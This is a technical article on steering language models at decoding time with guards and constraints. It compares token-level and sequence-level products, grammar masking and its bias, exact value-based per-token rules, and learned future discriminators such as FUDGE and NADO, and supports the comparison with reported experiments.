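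Using a single draft is the same as using the plain token-level method. With the product and the minimum, accuracy tended to rise over the first few additional drafts and level off by about ten. The closeness measure stopped improving much at 10 to 25 drafts. On the JSON task, Llama took 0.33 seconds per example alone, 1.93 with token-level multiplication and 4.62 with ten drafts. The correction therefore more than doubled the token-level method's time, for a gain that was positive on balance but often too small to distinguish from noise.

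These results all come from moderately sized models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, on tasks with a single criterion of correctness. Both models in each pair were also meant to give the right answer. A guard and a base model that tends to produce harmful outputs are a different kind of pair, because they disagree most on those harmful outputs, which are the ones that matter.

### A correction that changed nothing

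The PoEM experiments are the clearest case where the two products differ but the measured outcome does not. Hamidieh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 20 versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, each on one stylistic score computed from the text by a program, such as formality, readability or the share of modal verbs. They then multiplied several of these versions to imitate a model trained on a weighted mixture of the scores. They also trained that model, so they could check the imitation against it.

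The researchers measured what they had lost by using the token-level shortcut for three such mixtures. For each of 16 prompts, they drew 64 responses of up to 96 tokens from the token-level product. They then weighted each response by its normalisers so that the weighted sample represented the sequence-level product. They did this at two strengths, where the strength is a number that multiplies all the experts' exponents.

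| Scores mixed | Strength | Effective sample size | Divergence between the products (nats) | Distance to trained model, token-level | Distance to trained model, sequence-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 53% | 0.62 | 25% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.29 | 48% | 0.65 | 35% | 38% |
| 4 | 1 | 34% | 1.10 | 22% | 28% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 20% | 1.48 | 19% | 30% |
| 8 | 1 | 21% | 1.59 | 45% | 61% |
| 8 | 2 | 11% | 2.72 | 51% | 76% |

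The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the token-level product from the sequence-level product, computed over whole responses. A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, so 2.72 nats means that a response sampled from the token-level product is typically about 15 times as probable under that product as under the sequence-level one. The effective sample size falls as the weights become more unequal. At 11 percent, the 64 weighted responses to a prompt carry about as much information as 7 unweighted ones. By either measure, the two products differed substantially, and they differed more when the mixture contained more scores.

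Reweighting changed the reward by at most 0.03 in any setting, on a scale where each score has a standard deviation of one. In the covariance formula, w varied widely, but responses with a high w were, on average, no more formal or readable than responses with a low w.

The last two columns give the divergence from the trained model as a percentage of the original model's divergence from it, so lower numbers are closer. The sequence-level product was further from the trained model in all six settings, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that rescaling at every token is not what limits their method on these models.

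According to the theory behind PoEM, the sequence-level product should match the trained model exactly if training has brought every version to the optimum for its score. But these versions had 28 training steps each, and when versions are only roughly optimal, combining them by the exact formula need not give the best match.

This measurement is less reliable for rare harms than for average style. Reweighting can only redistribute probability among responses that the token-level product generated, so it misses any text that the sequence-level product favours but that never appeared in the 64 attempts. With so few effective samples, the weighted averages are also noisy and tend to stay close to the unweighted ones. A change of half a standard deviation in average reward would probably still have shown up in at least one of the six settings, but a change in the frequency of an unusual response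 could easily have been missed.

### Leaving out the rescaling in ordinary sampling

Cut-offs on unlikely tokens offer another test, with only one language model. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studied two common cut-offs. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-π sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least π, and DExperts used this rule with π = 0.9. Both amount to multiplying the model's probabilities by a guard that scores each kept token 1 and every other token 0. The normaliser at each step is then the share of probability that the cut-off keeps.

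Ordinary samplers rescale after each cut. Gareev and colleagues built versions that make the same cuts but rescale only once, over complete texts, so that the surviving texts keep the relative probabilities the model originally gave them. They ran both versions on four Pythia models, which are small research models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using eight values of k and eight of π. They generated texts of at most 512 tokens without prompts and measured quality mainly with MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones.

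In most configurations, the version that rescales only once produced worse text. The usual method, which distorts the model's probabilities, produced longer and less repetitive passages. Gareev and colleagues conclude that this distortion is part of why the usual samplers work well.

The reason is probably the size of the normalisers. Suppose the cut-off keeps 99 percent of the probability at each step of a repetitive passage, where the next word is obvious, and 90 percent at each step of a varied one. Over 100 tokens, the repetitive passage gains an advantage of almost 14,000 to 1, the ratio of 0.99^100 to 0.9^100. Rescaling at every step removes this advantage, but rescaling once does not. Rescaling once also favours short texts, because they go through fewer cuts. Here w does vary with a property that readers care about, and following the sequence-level product makes the text worse in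 that respect.

Gareev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the two versions can diverge. The divergence is at most the maximum text length times the logarithm of one over the smallest share of probability kept at any step, and for some language models it does grow in proportion to the maximum length. With a π of 0.9 and 512 tokens, the limit is about 54 nats. For top-k at the same length, with a k of 50 and Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it is over 3,500 nats. These are worst cases, and typical divergences are presumably much lower.

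The quality scores may rest on samples that don't accurately represent the single-rescaling version. To obtain each text from that version, the experimenters drew 500 complete texts with the ordinary sampler and moved from one to the next by a rule that favours texts the ordinary sampler produces too rarely. The number of draws this correction needs tends to grow exponentially with the divergence between the two versions, and 500 draws correspond to a divergence of only about 6 nats. Where the true divergence was larger, the experiment tested something between the two versions. The models are also old and small by current standards, and more capable models may be less prone to repetition.

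### Even disagreement and early forks

How much the models' disagreement varies between prefixes explains much of the contrast between these results. For example, at many points in a text, a formal model prefers "purchase" and an informal one "buy", and they will disagree in much the same way at the next such choice, whichever word came before. The normalisers are then similar along every path and nearly cancel out when paths are compared. Any remaining variation comes from many small differences spread over the response, and no single choice decides the final score. Most of the 20 scores in PoEM are rates or averages over words, which probably explains the negligible change in reward, though the experiment did not test this by including a score of another kind.

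In the physicist-and-author test, the first word largely determines the outcome. Once the text begins with "a", a name that fits both prompts is very unlikely. The two-step example and the web service that reads files for its visitors have the same form. After the web service's code joins a visitor's file name to a folder, its safety depends on one check. If a guard and a base model assign very different probabilities to what follows that line, but similar probabilities to what follows some safer design, then the normalisers differ between the two designs, and the difference tracks the harm.

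The size of the difference also depends on how closely the models are related. All the versions in PoEM were made by briefly training the same small model, so they assign similar probabilities at most steps. Since their exponents also sum to one, their normalisers should stay close to one. The exponents for the physicist and author prompts summed to two, so uncertainty about the next token could lower their normalisers even where the two prompts agreed.

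The token-level product can work even when a property shows only at the end of a response. Hamidieh and colleagues also trained one version of the same small model to answer mathematics problems correctly and another to keep its responses near a short length, then multiplied the two token by token. In three mixtures, the result's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of a model trained on both goals, and its average length was within 15 tokens. The best single version differed from that model by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. Whether a final answer is correct depends on the whole solution, but the version trained on correct answers had learned which early steps tend to lead to a correct one, and its next-token probabilities reflected this. Nobody reweighted these outputs to the sequence-level product, so the size of any remaining gap is unknown.

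None of these experiments measures a whole-output harm. DExperts measures toxic wording in 20 tokens, and the others measure correct answers, style and resemblance to human text. These averages could stay the same even if a rare harmful output became ten times as common. PoEM's comparison drew 1,024 responses per setting, so a harm that occurs once in a thousand responses would have appeared about once. A direct test would need long outputs, a checker that judges only complete outputs, base and guard models that disagree after only some early choices, and enough samples to count the failures under both products.

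## Which per-token rule would enforce a whole-output veto exactly?

The simplest guard for a whole output is a checker that reads the finished text and returns 1 if it is acceptable and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the base model's probabilities for complete outputs by these scores, then rescaling once, removes every unacceptable text and keeps the others in their original proportions. The result is the base model's distribution conditioned on an acceptable output. A system can sample from this distribution by generating complete drafts and discarding those that fail. To sample from it with a single draft, the system needs a rule to apply at each token.

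A per-token rule could check whether the text so far is acceptable, check whether any acceptable completion exists, or calculate how likely the base model is to write one. Only the third gives the same distribution over outputs as the whole-output veto.

### Ruling out dead ends

A myopic filter tests whether the text is acceptable so far. Suppose a model writes three binary digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, and a string is acceptable if it contains exactly two 1s. The filter allows 00 because it does not contain too many 1s. But no third digit can make 00 acceptable, so a quarter of all drafts reach a dead end. A filter that tests whether an acceptable completion exists would block the second 0, so no draft would get stuck.

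Software that makes language models write valid code or structured data approximates this existence test. At each step, it finds the tokens that could continue some valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest. This is usually called grammar masking, because a formal grammar defines which texts are valid. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note that open-source tools such as Outlines and XGrammar work this way and that commercial services also constrain their output. They describe two ways masking fails.

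One problem is that the output may never become valid. The usual masks check only that some valid completion exists, however long, but real outputs have a token limit. A model writing JSON can keep opening new braces, and the mask permits each one because enough closing braces could still follow. If the output reaches the limit before the braces are closed, it is invalid even though every token passed the check.

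Dang and colleagues fix this with globally constrained decoding, or GCD. The developer expresses the constraint as a finite automaton, a set of states with rules for which tokens lead from one state to another. The program then works backwards from the states where a text may end to find the states from which the text can finish in one more token, in two, and so on up to the limit. During generation, it permits a token only if the text can still finish within the remaining tokens.

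In a test of 1,000 requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to write a correctly formatted function call within 128 tokens. Of the outputs in JSON format, 95.4 percent were valid with ordinary masking and 16 weighted drafts, and all were valid with GCD. GCD took 10 percent longer per token than unconstrained generation, and ordinary masking took 8 percent longer.

The other failure is bias, which GCD does not remove. Dang and colleagues illustrate it with three binary digits, exactly one of which must be 1. The base model gives 001, 010 and 100 the same probability, so each should get 1/3. Masking leaves the first digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, because a valid string can start with either. After 0, the second digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, so 001 and 010 get 1/4 each. After 1, only zeros can follow, so 100 gets 1/2. Every permitted prefix can be completed within three digits, so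 a mask that counts the remaining tokens gives the same result.

The bias can be much larger. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give an example with five-digit binary strings. A string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros, while a string that starts with 1 can continue with any digits. This makes 17 valid strings, all equally likely under the base model. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

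### A lossless method with the wrong target

Developers often combine masking with speculative decoding, a technique for faster generation. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. An acceptance rule then keeps or replaces the drafted tokens so that the output follows exactly the distribution the large model would have produced alone. The technique is lossless in this sense, but adding a grammar mask does not necessarily yield the large model's own distribution over valid texts.

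Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that adding speculative decoding to masking does not change the output distribution, which they call the locally projected distribution. The proof is a short application of the known guarantee that the acceptance rule preserves whatever next-token probabilities it receives as its target. With masking, those are the masked and rescaled probabilities.

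To check the prediction, they sampled from 33 combinations of model and grammar, covering four families of language models. They measured differences by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no outputs. The samples were never more than 0.007 from the locally projected distribution.

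The distance between that distribution and the correct one was often large. For strings of balanced brackets, at most 16 characters long and nested at most three deep, it was 0.418 with a toy model and 0.996 with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B figure is an extreme case, because without a mask that model would write a valid bracket string only about once in ten million attempts. On small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance for Qwen3-8B ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. These formats are closer to practical use, although real ones usually allow far more strings.

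In the bracket experiments, the bias favored longer, more deeply nested strings. Masked strings averaged 5.85 characters, against 2.77 under the correct distribution. This is probably because each newly opened bracket makes the model less likely to close everything correctly, and the mask doesn't adjust for this as long as closing everything remains possible.

Nie and colleagues also show that masking gives the correct probabilities at a given step if and only if the base model is equally likely to end up with a valid text after each permitted token. When that likelihood differs between tokens, a correct rule has to use it.

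### Weighting tokens by their value

The value of a prefix s, written V(s), is the probability that the text will be acceptable when complete if the base model continues from s. For a finished text it is 1 or 0. Let V(s, t) be the value after adding the token t. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of t, given the prefix and given that the finished text is acceptable:

p(t | s, acceptable) = p(t | s) × V(s, t) / V(s)

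The rule multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the new value, V(s, t), to the old one, V(s). Tokens that make an acceptable ending more likely gain probability, tokens that make it less likely lose some, and tokens that make it impossible get zero. The new probabilities need no rescaling because V(s) is the average of V(s, t) over the possible next tokens, which makes them add up to one.

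In the five-digit example, the value at the start is 17/32, because 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. The value is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1. The multipliers are therefore 2/17 for 0 and 32/17 for 1. They change the first digit's probabilities from 1/2 each to the correct values, 1/17 and 16/17.

Applying the rule at every step gives the right probability for the complete text. Let V₀ be the value at the start and V₁ to Vₘ the values after each of the m steps. The probability of the output y is then

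p(y) × (V₁ / V₀) × (V₂ / V₁) × … × (Vₘ / Vₘ₋₁) = p(y) × Vₘ / V₀

Each value between the first and last appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these values cancel and the product is Vₘ/V₀. Vₘ is 1 for an acceptable text and 0 for any other, so the rule divides the original probability of each acceptable text by V₀ and gives every other text probability 0. For the string 100 in the three-digit example, the values are 3/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and the multipliers are 2/3, 2 and 2. Their product is 8/3, which raises the string's probability from 1/8 to 1/3.

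Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, derived this rule by requiring that the new distribution over complete outputs never produce an unacceptable text and otherwise stay as close as possible to the base model. They also proved that only one set of next-token probabilities meets both requirements. The checker's verdict alone does not determine how to divide credit among the tokens, a point that *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) makes about rewards in general. Many sets of multipliers have the right product over a whole text, but only the ratios of values also make the next-token probabilities add up to one at every step. Probability theorists call this construction a Doob h-transform.

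In the two-step example, where the base model almost always ends harmfully after the token *a*, the value is 0.01 after *a*, 1 after *b*, and 0.505 at the start. The table compares the existence test with the value rule.

| Complete output | Base model | Existence test | Value rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, harmful ending | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| a, safe ending | 0.5% | 50% | 1% |
| b, safe ending | 50% | 50% | 99% |

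Both rules eliminate the harmful output, but the existence test leaves the probability of *a* at 50 percent. The value rule multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.505, which reduces it to about 1 percent. After *a*, the value rule multiplies the safe ending's probability by 1 / 0.01, which raises it from 1 percent to 100 percent.

The rule depends on how often the unfiltered base model would go wrong after *a*, even though the filtered sampler never will, because those failures show how much of the base model's probability after *a* belongs to acceptable texts. Sampling must account for that share to keep the acceptable texts in their original proportions. The filtered sampler's own success rate would be 1 for every prefix with an acceptable completion, so a rule that used it would be the existence test again.

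The value is also a special case of F, the factor that the token-level product leaves out. When the guard is a checker, F is the sum of the base model's probabilities for the acceptable remainders, which equals the value. This sum does not penalise unpredictable text, because a hundred acceptable remainders with probability 0.01 each give the same value as a single certain one.

### Graded scores

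Many guards return a score instead of a verdict, such as a rating of how polite or how safe a text is. Let R(y) be the score, or reward, of a finished text, and let λ be a strength that determines how much the reward counts. The sequence-level target is then

p(y) × exp(λR(y)) / Z

Researchers in reinforcement learning derive the same formula by finding the distribution that maximizes average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that model, divided by λ.

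The exact per-token rule has the same form as before, with a different quantity in place of the value. Let E(s) be the average of exp(λR(y)) over the texts that the base model would write from the prefix s. The multiplier for a token t is E(s, t) / E(s). The proof in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the fact that a prefix's total weight in the target is its probability under the base model times E. Dividing the prefix's weight with the new token by its weight without it gives the rule. The product of these ratios also telescopes, leaving exp(λR(y)) / Z for the finished text. *PITA* (2025), which describes a method for steering a model by people's preferences, also expresses the exact quantity in terms of the rewards of texts that the base model generates.

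A common shortcut uses the exponential of the average reward instead of the average of the exponential. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) and *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) both put the expected future reward in the exponent. An average reward is easier to learn than an average of exponentials, which a few high-reward texts can dominate. But the two quantities are equal only when the reward is already certain.

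Suppose in the two-step example a safe ending has a reward of 1, a harmful ending has a reward of 0, and λ is 5. A safe ending then has weight e⁵, or about 148, and a harmful ending has weight 1. After *b* the reward is certain, so E is about 148 under either calculation. After *a*, the exact average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 148, or about 2.47. The average reward after *a* is 0.01, so the shortcut gives e^0.05, or about 1.05.

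With the exact rule, the sampler starts with *a* 1.64 percent of the time and 0.66 percent of outputs are harmful. With the shortcut, these rates fall to 0.70 percent and 0.28 percent. Once *a* is written, both rules choose the harmful ending 40 percent of the time, because the next token completes the text and its reward is certain.

The shortcut looks safer here only because the harm follows the uncertain token. The exponential curves upward, so the average of exponentials is never below the exponential of the average, and the gap is large when the possible rewards are spread out. The shortcut therefore always undervalues uncertain prefixes compared with certain ones. Now suppose that *b* always ends in harm and that *a* ends safely half of the time. The exact rule leaves 2.0 percent of outputs harmful, while the shortcut leaves 8.2 percent because it undervalues *a*, the only token that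 can lead to a safe text.

The error depends on the strength of the preference, λ. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) converts the exact quantity back to the scale of the reward, as log E(s) / λ, and shows that the result lies between the average and maximum possible rewards. It approaches the average when λ is small and the maximum when λ is large. After *a*, with λ at 5, it is 0.18, while the average is 0.01 and the maximum is 1. The shortcut is therefore nearly exact for a weak preference but can be badly wrong for the strong preference that a veto requires.

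With rewards of 1 and 0, the exact rule becomes the value rule in the limit of very large λ, while the shortcut always chooses the token with the highest value. In the example with exactly one 1 among three digits, the value is 1/2 after a first digit of 0 and 1/4 after a first digit of 1. The shortcut would therefore never produce 100, although it is as acceptable as 010 and 001.

Meng and colleagues replace the strength with a target share of acceptable outputs, which the developer specifies. The multiplier is a weighted sum, for the new prefix, of the value and its complement (the probability of an unacceptable ending), divided by the same sum for the old prefix. With rewards of 1 and 0, this rule is equivalent to the exact graded rule. In the original two-step example, a strength of 5 corresponds to a share of 99.34 percent.

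### Why the exact value is out of reach

The value of a prefix is a sum over every text that the base model could still write, and even ten more tokens leave far too many to enumerate. A program can estimate the sum by having the base model finish the text several times and counting the acceptable results. Nie and colleagues did this in the bracket experiment with the toy model. Eight completions for each candidate token reduced the distance to the correct distribution from 0.418 to 0.018, but required about 86 runs of the model for every position in the text.

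The bracket strings had at most 16 characters, and longer texts need much more computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 185 completions are enough to estimate a value to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. If 50 candidate tokens are worth considering and each completion runs for 500 tokens, choosing a single token requires generating more than 4 million. An error of 0.1 is also too large to distinguish true values of 0.01 and 0.02.

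For some constraints, even a clever method cannot avoid heavy computation. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) showed that scoring a finished text can be easy even when the next-token probabilities needed to produce it are intractable. In the paper's construction, each text consists of a logical formula followed by a true or false value for every variable, and a text is acceptable if those values make the formula true. Checking a finished text is quick because it only requires inserting the values and evaluating the formula.

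The first setting after the formula is difficult because "true" has a probability above zero there only if the formula has a solution in which the first variable is true. For any formula, Lin and colleagues can build a slightly larger one that has such a solution exactly when the original has any solution at all. A model that computed its next-token probabilities correctly would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution. No known method solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

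Under a standard assumption of this kind, Lin and colleagues prove that no language model can produce the right next-token probabilities for all such texts if its size and computation per token grow only polynomially with text length. This holds however much the model is trained, and even if the probabilities only need to be correct to within a constant factor. The same limit applies to a guard that must compute the exact value of each prefix.

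This result concerns the worst case, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether it holds for most sets of texts that are easy to check. A filter for insults probably contains no hidden logic puzzle, but program code is more likely to contain one because an early choice in a program can determine in complicated ways whether any sound completion exists.

One workaround they describe is to let the model write hidden text before the output, as a language model does when it reasons before answering. Hidden text added after the output gives the model no extra power. With hidden text first, the model can generate outputs that an ordinary model could not, but the probability of a given output becomes hard to compute, because many different hidden texts could have led to it. A product of experts needs those probabilities, so such a model can be awkward to use in one even if it generates good text.

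Computing the exact value is similarly hard for formal grammars. Nie and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard for context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets and most programming languages. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The result holds even if the base model picks every symbol with equal probability. The value is then the fraction of completions of a given length that are valid, so computing it means counting the valid ones.

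### Exact values for a simpler model

If the value is intractable for the base model, a program can compute it for a simpler model that imitates the base model. Dang and colleagues do this in a second method, probabilistic GCD (P-GCD). Their simpler model is a hidden Markov model, in which each token depends only on a hidden state that changes from one token to the next. They trained it on 2 million samples from the base model. Drawing the samples took about two hours on one graphics processor, and training took up to three more.

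A hidden Markov model's state is its only record of the earlier text, so a program can add up the probabilities of all its valid continuations exactly. The program works backwards from the end, as GCD does, but stores a probability for each state instead of a yes or no. P-GCD then combines the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the base model. It runs several weighted drafts to correct for errors in the hidden Markov model's imitation of the base model.

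Dang and colleagues compared the methods on 500 requests to write a database query, again with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each figure is the percentage of queries that returned the right result.

| Drafts | Ordinary masking | GCD | P-GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

With a single draft, P-GCD was the least accurate of the three, which Dang and colleagues say is because nothing corrects the imitation model's errors. It was ahead with four drafts and roughly level with GCD at eight. The differences are small for a test of 500 queries. On the function-calling task, Dang and colleagues report that ordinary masking rose from 66.4 percent with one draft to 69.7 percent with 16, and that P-GCD with its largest imitation model rose from 66.5 to 71.6 percent. Generation took 3 to 10 times as long as without constraints, depending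 on the size of the imitation model.

Finite automata cannot describe nesting of unlimited depth. Maene and Van den Broeck (2026), in *Tractable Constrained Generation with LL(1) Grammars*, extend the approach to a common class of context-free grammars in which the next symbol always determines which rule applies. The imitation model's exact value can be calculated for these grammars, but the computation required grows with the cube of the text's length. They therefore compute the probability that the text will still have a valid completion after the next k tokens. When k is zero, this is the ordinary mask, and as k grows, it approaches the exact value. For any finite k, the estimate can be too high but never too low, because a text that can still be completed after k tokens may later become impossible to complete.

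In a test of the method, Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, wrote chemical formulas in a standard notation. With a window of four tokens, it produced as large a share of valid molecules as a model with about twice as many parameters, at the same diversity, and ran 8.3 percent faster. A chemistry program judged validity by stricter rules than the grammar's, so the improvement went beyond syntax.

These calculations depend on a formal description of the acceptable texts. Developers can write one for JSON, database queries, chemical notation and even verbatim copying from a known book. Nobody has a grammar for dangerous instructions or insecure programs, so the value for those harms has to come from examples of finished texts that a person or a checker has judged.

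## How do future discriminators judge an unfinished text?

A finished text with a verdict also provides information about unfinished texts, because each of its prefixes is an example of one that led to that verdict. Yang and Klein (2021) used this idea in *FUDGE* to train a future discriminator, a classifier that estimates the value of a prefix.

### One label for every prefix

Suppose a dataset contains a 50-token text labeled "formal". Yang and Klein cut such a text after every token and give all 50 prefixes that label. The shortest prefix may be just "I", which is neither formal nor informal. But many other texts also start with "I", so the classifier receives that prefix with both labels. The usual training loss is lowest when the classifier's output for a prefix equals the share of its labels that are "formal". If 300 of 1,000 texts that start with "I" are formal, the best output is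 0.3.

When the training texts come from the base model, this share estimates the prefix's value. Most prefixes longer than a few words occur only once in any dataset, so the classifier has to generalise from similar ones. A classifier trained only on complete texts would treat the prefix as a complete text, which makes it a myopic filter.

### One decoding step

Yang and Klein illustrate generation with a sentence that should end up formal. The first two tokens are already written, and the candidates for the third include "want" and "prefer". The example below shows this step with invented numbers and only three candidates.

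| Candidate | Base model | Estimated value | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| need | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| prefer | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

For each candidate token, the discriminator reads the prefix with that token added and estimates how likely the finished sentence is to be formal. The system multiplies these estimates by the base model's probabilities, rescales the products to sum to 1, and samples a token. "Prefer" becomes almost three times as likely as under the base model. The products sum to 0.29, the estimated probability of a formal sentence before the new token is added, so rescaling divides by the same number as the exact rule and introduces no error as long as the estimates are right.

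Scoring all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens this way would take too long, so FUDGE considers only the 200 that the base model ranks highest. This is a hard veto on the rest, so FUDGE cannot choose the token ranked 201st even if it is the only one that leads to an acceptable text. In a test on keeping to a topic, passages averaged 0.54 on-topic words with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so the cut-off had little effect there. Yang and Klein name the cut-off, along with errors in the estimates, as a reason FUDGE cannot guarantee the desired attribute.

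### Couplets, topics and formal translations

In the first of three tasks, GPT-2 Medium received the opening line of the final couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. It had to add a line of ten syllables in iambic metre that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. A program checked all three properties. With FUDGE, the model succeeded 44 percent of the time. Without FUDGE it never did, and a version fine-tuned for the task reached 21 percent. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45 percent of the time, but the program rejected loose rhymes and words missing from a modern pronouncing dictionary.

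One of the successful lines had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have made sense and rhymed, but it would have come too early. The system wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. A filter that rewarded rhyming words as soon as they fitted would not have favoured "pretty".

The training data for this task was 10 million texts from GPT-2, which contained almost no correct couplets. Metre, rhyme and sentence endings are each common enough to learn separately, so Yang and Klein trained a discriminator for each and multiplied their estimates. Multiplying them assumes that the three properties are independent given the prefix.

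Couplets are a fairly easy case for look-ahead, since a program can enforce metre and rhyme word by word. Yang and Klein acknowledge that Hafez, an older poetry system that uses such rules, could score perfectly. They call these constraints "prefix-checkable" and note that topic and formality usually are not.

For the topic task, the discriminator estimated whether a given word would appear later in the text. FUDGE generated 420 passages of 80 tokens on seven topics, and crowd workers compared them with passages from other methods. In the comparison with unsteered GPT-2, the workers judged 78 percent of FUDGE's passages to be on topic, against 16 percent of GPT-2's. They also rated FUDGE's text slightly more fluent, at 4.30 out of 5 compared with 4.11.

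The gains were smaller in translation, where the system had to turn informal Spanish conversation into formal English. FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations, from 16.98 to 17.96. A separate model that rewrote the finished translations in a formal style reached a formality score of 0.96, but BLEU fell to 7.87 because the rewrites lost much of the meaning.

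### Pushing the next token towards an attribute

The main competitor in these tests was PPLM, which has no trained estimate of the final outcome. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steered GPT-2 by changing its internal activations during generation. At each step, an attribute model scores the text, and PPLM calculates a small change to the stored activations that would raise the score and applies it. It repeats this 3 to 10 times before computing new next-token probabilities. To keep the text fluent, it then takes a token-level product of the new and original probabilities, with exponents that sum to one.

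For topics, the score is the probability that the next token is on a list of keywords. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on complete sentences and applied it to the text so far plus an estimate of the next token. They call this approach greedy. It favors tokens that make the text look positive now, whether or not the text is likely to end that way.

PPLM still had a large effect. Human judges rated 46.9 percent of its passages as on topic, up from 11.1 percent for plain GPT-2, and 39.6 percent as having the right sentiment, up from 19.3 percent. Generating several complete passages with plain GPT-2 and keeping the one with the best score raised the sentiment figure to 41.5 percent, about as much as PPLM's changes to the activations did. Combining the two methods raised it to 73.7 percent. For topics, keeping the best passage raised the figure only to 15.8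 percent, presumably because plain GPT-2 rarely produces a passage on a given topic by chance.

Dathathri and colleagues concluded that changing activations, as PPLM does, works better than reweighting the output probabilities. But the reweighting method they tested only raised the probability of topic keywords at the next step. FUDGE also only reweights probabilities, yet crowd workers judged 74 percent of its passages to be on topic, against 45 percent for PPLM. The earlier reweighting method was probably weak because of the scores it used. PPLM also failed on every couplet, but Yang and Klein found that its predictors for metre and rhyme were very poor, so the lack of look-ahead alone cannot explain that failure.

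### Labels for the base model's own texts

Meng and colleagues, who derived the exact per-token rule, also trained a network to approximate it. Their method, NADO (2022), samples complete outputs from the base model and uses an oracle to label each one as acceptable or not. The oracle can be a program or a classifier, and it only needs to work on complete texts. The network then learns to predict the final label from every prefix, as in FUDGE.

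The main difference is that NADO's training texts always come from the base model. This matters, for example, for the web service that joins a visitor's file name to a folder. Suppose that in a collection of carefully reviewed programs, 95 percent of those that do this then check the path, while the base model adds the check only 10 percent of the time. A discriminator trained on the reviewed programs would learn a value of 0.95 for this prefix, but the true value is 0.1 because the base model will write the rest.

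FUDGE's couplet and topic discriminators were trained on text generated by GPT-2, so this criticism applies mainly to its formality discriminator, which was trained on a separate collection of labelled sentences. But Yang and Klein also consider it an advantage that developers can replace the base model with any other that uses the same tokens. The discriminator's estimates remain correct only if the new model continues texts in much the same way. For example, if a better programming model added the check 90 percent of the time, a discriminator trained for its predecessor would keep penalising a design that had become mostly safe.

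NADO also adds a consistency term to the training loss, because the true value of a prefix is the average of the possible values one token later. If the network estimates 0.5 for a prefix but 0.9 and 0.3 after two equally likely next tokens, the average is 0.6 and the loss penalises the mismatch. Checking this takes little compute because the network produces estimates for the whole vocabulary at once, which also removes the need to stop at 200 candidates. Meng and colleagues say that generation takes at most twice as long as with the base model alone.

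"Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle" proves that consistency limits the damage from estimation errors. If every estimate is within a factor δ of the true value, the divergence between the correct distribution over complete outputs and the one NADO produces is less than (2L + 2) × ln δ for texts of L tokens. If the estimates are also perfectly consistent, the limit is 2 × ln δ, whatever the length. For 100 tokens and estimates within a factor of 1.1, these limits are about 19 nats and 0.19 nats.

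With consistent estimates, no rescaling is necessary, so the cancellation that makes the exact rule work also removes errors at intermediate steps. An estimate that is too high at one step raises the probability of reaching that prefix and lowers the probability of what follows by the same factor, leaving only the errors at the start and the end. In practice, training only encourages consistency, and nothing guarantees that a network's estimates stay within a fixed factor of the truth. This is hard to achieve for small values, since an estimate of 0.02 is off by a factor of two when the true value is 0.01.

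### How well NADO worked

In one test, GPT-2 Large had to write a sentence containing a given set of words. A version fine-tuned for the task included 87.0 percent of the words, and adding NADO raised this to 97.1 percent. BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, rose from 23.5 to 30.8. Human judges gave the sentences an overall score of 2.47 out of 3 with NADO and 2.37 without it, and gave sentences written by people 2.56.

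Meng and colleagues also tried a version of GPT-2 that did not receive the required words and included only 8.5 percent of them. Samples from such a model contain very few successes for the network to learn from, so they first trained the network directly on successful sentences, which raised coverage to 79.7 percent. They then drew new samples from the partly steered model, which succeeds more often, and gave each sample an importance weight to correct for the difference between that model's distribution and the base model's. Coverage reached 96.1 percent. The same method could help with rare harms, by steering the base model towards them to collect examples, but Meng and colleagues did not test that.

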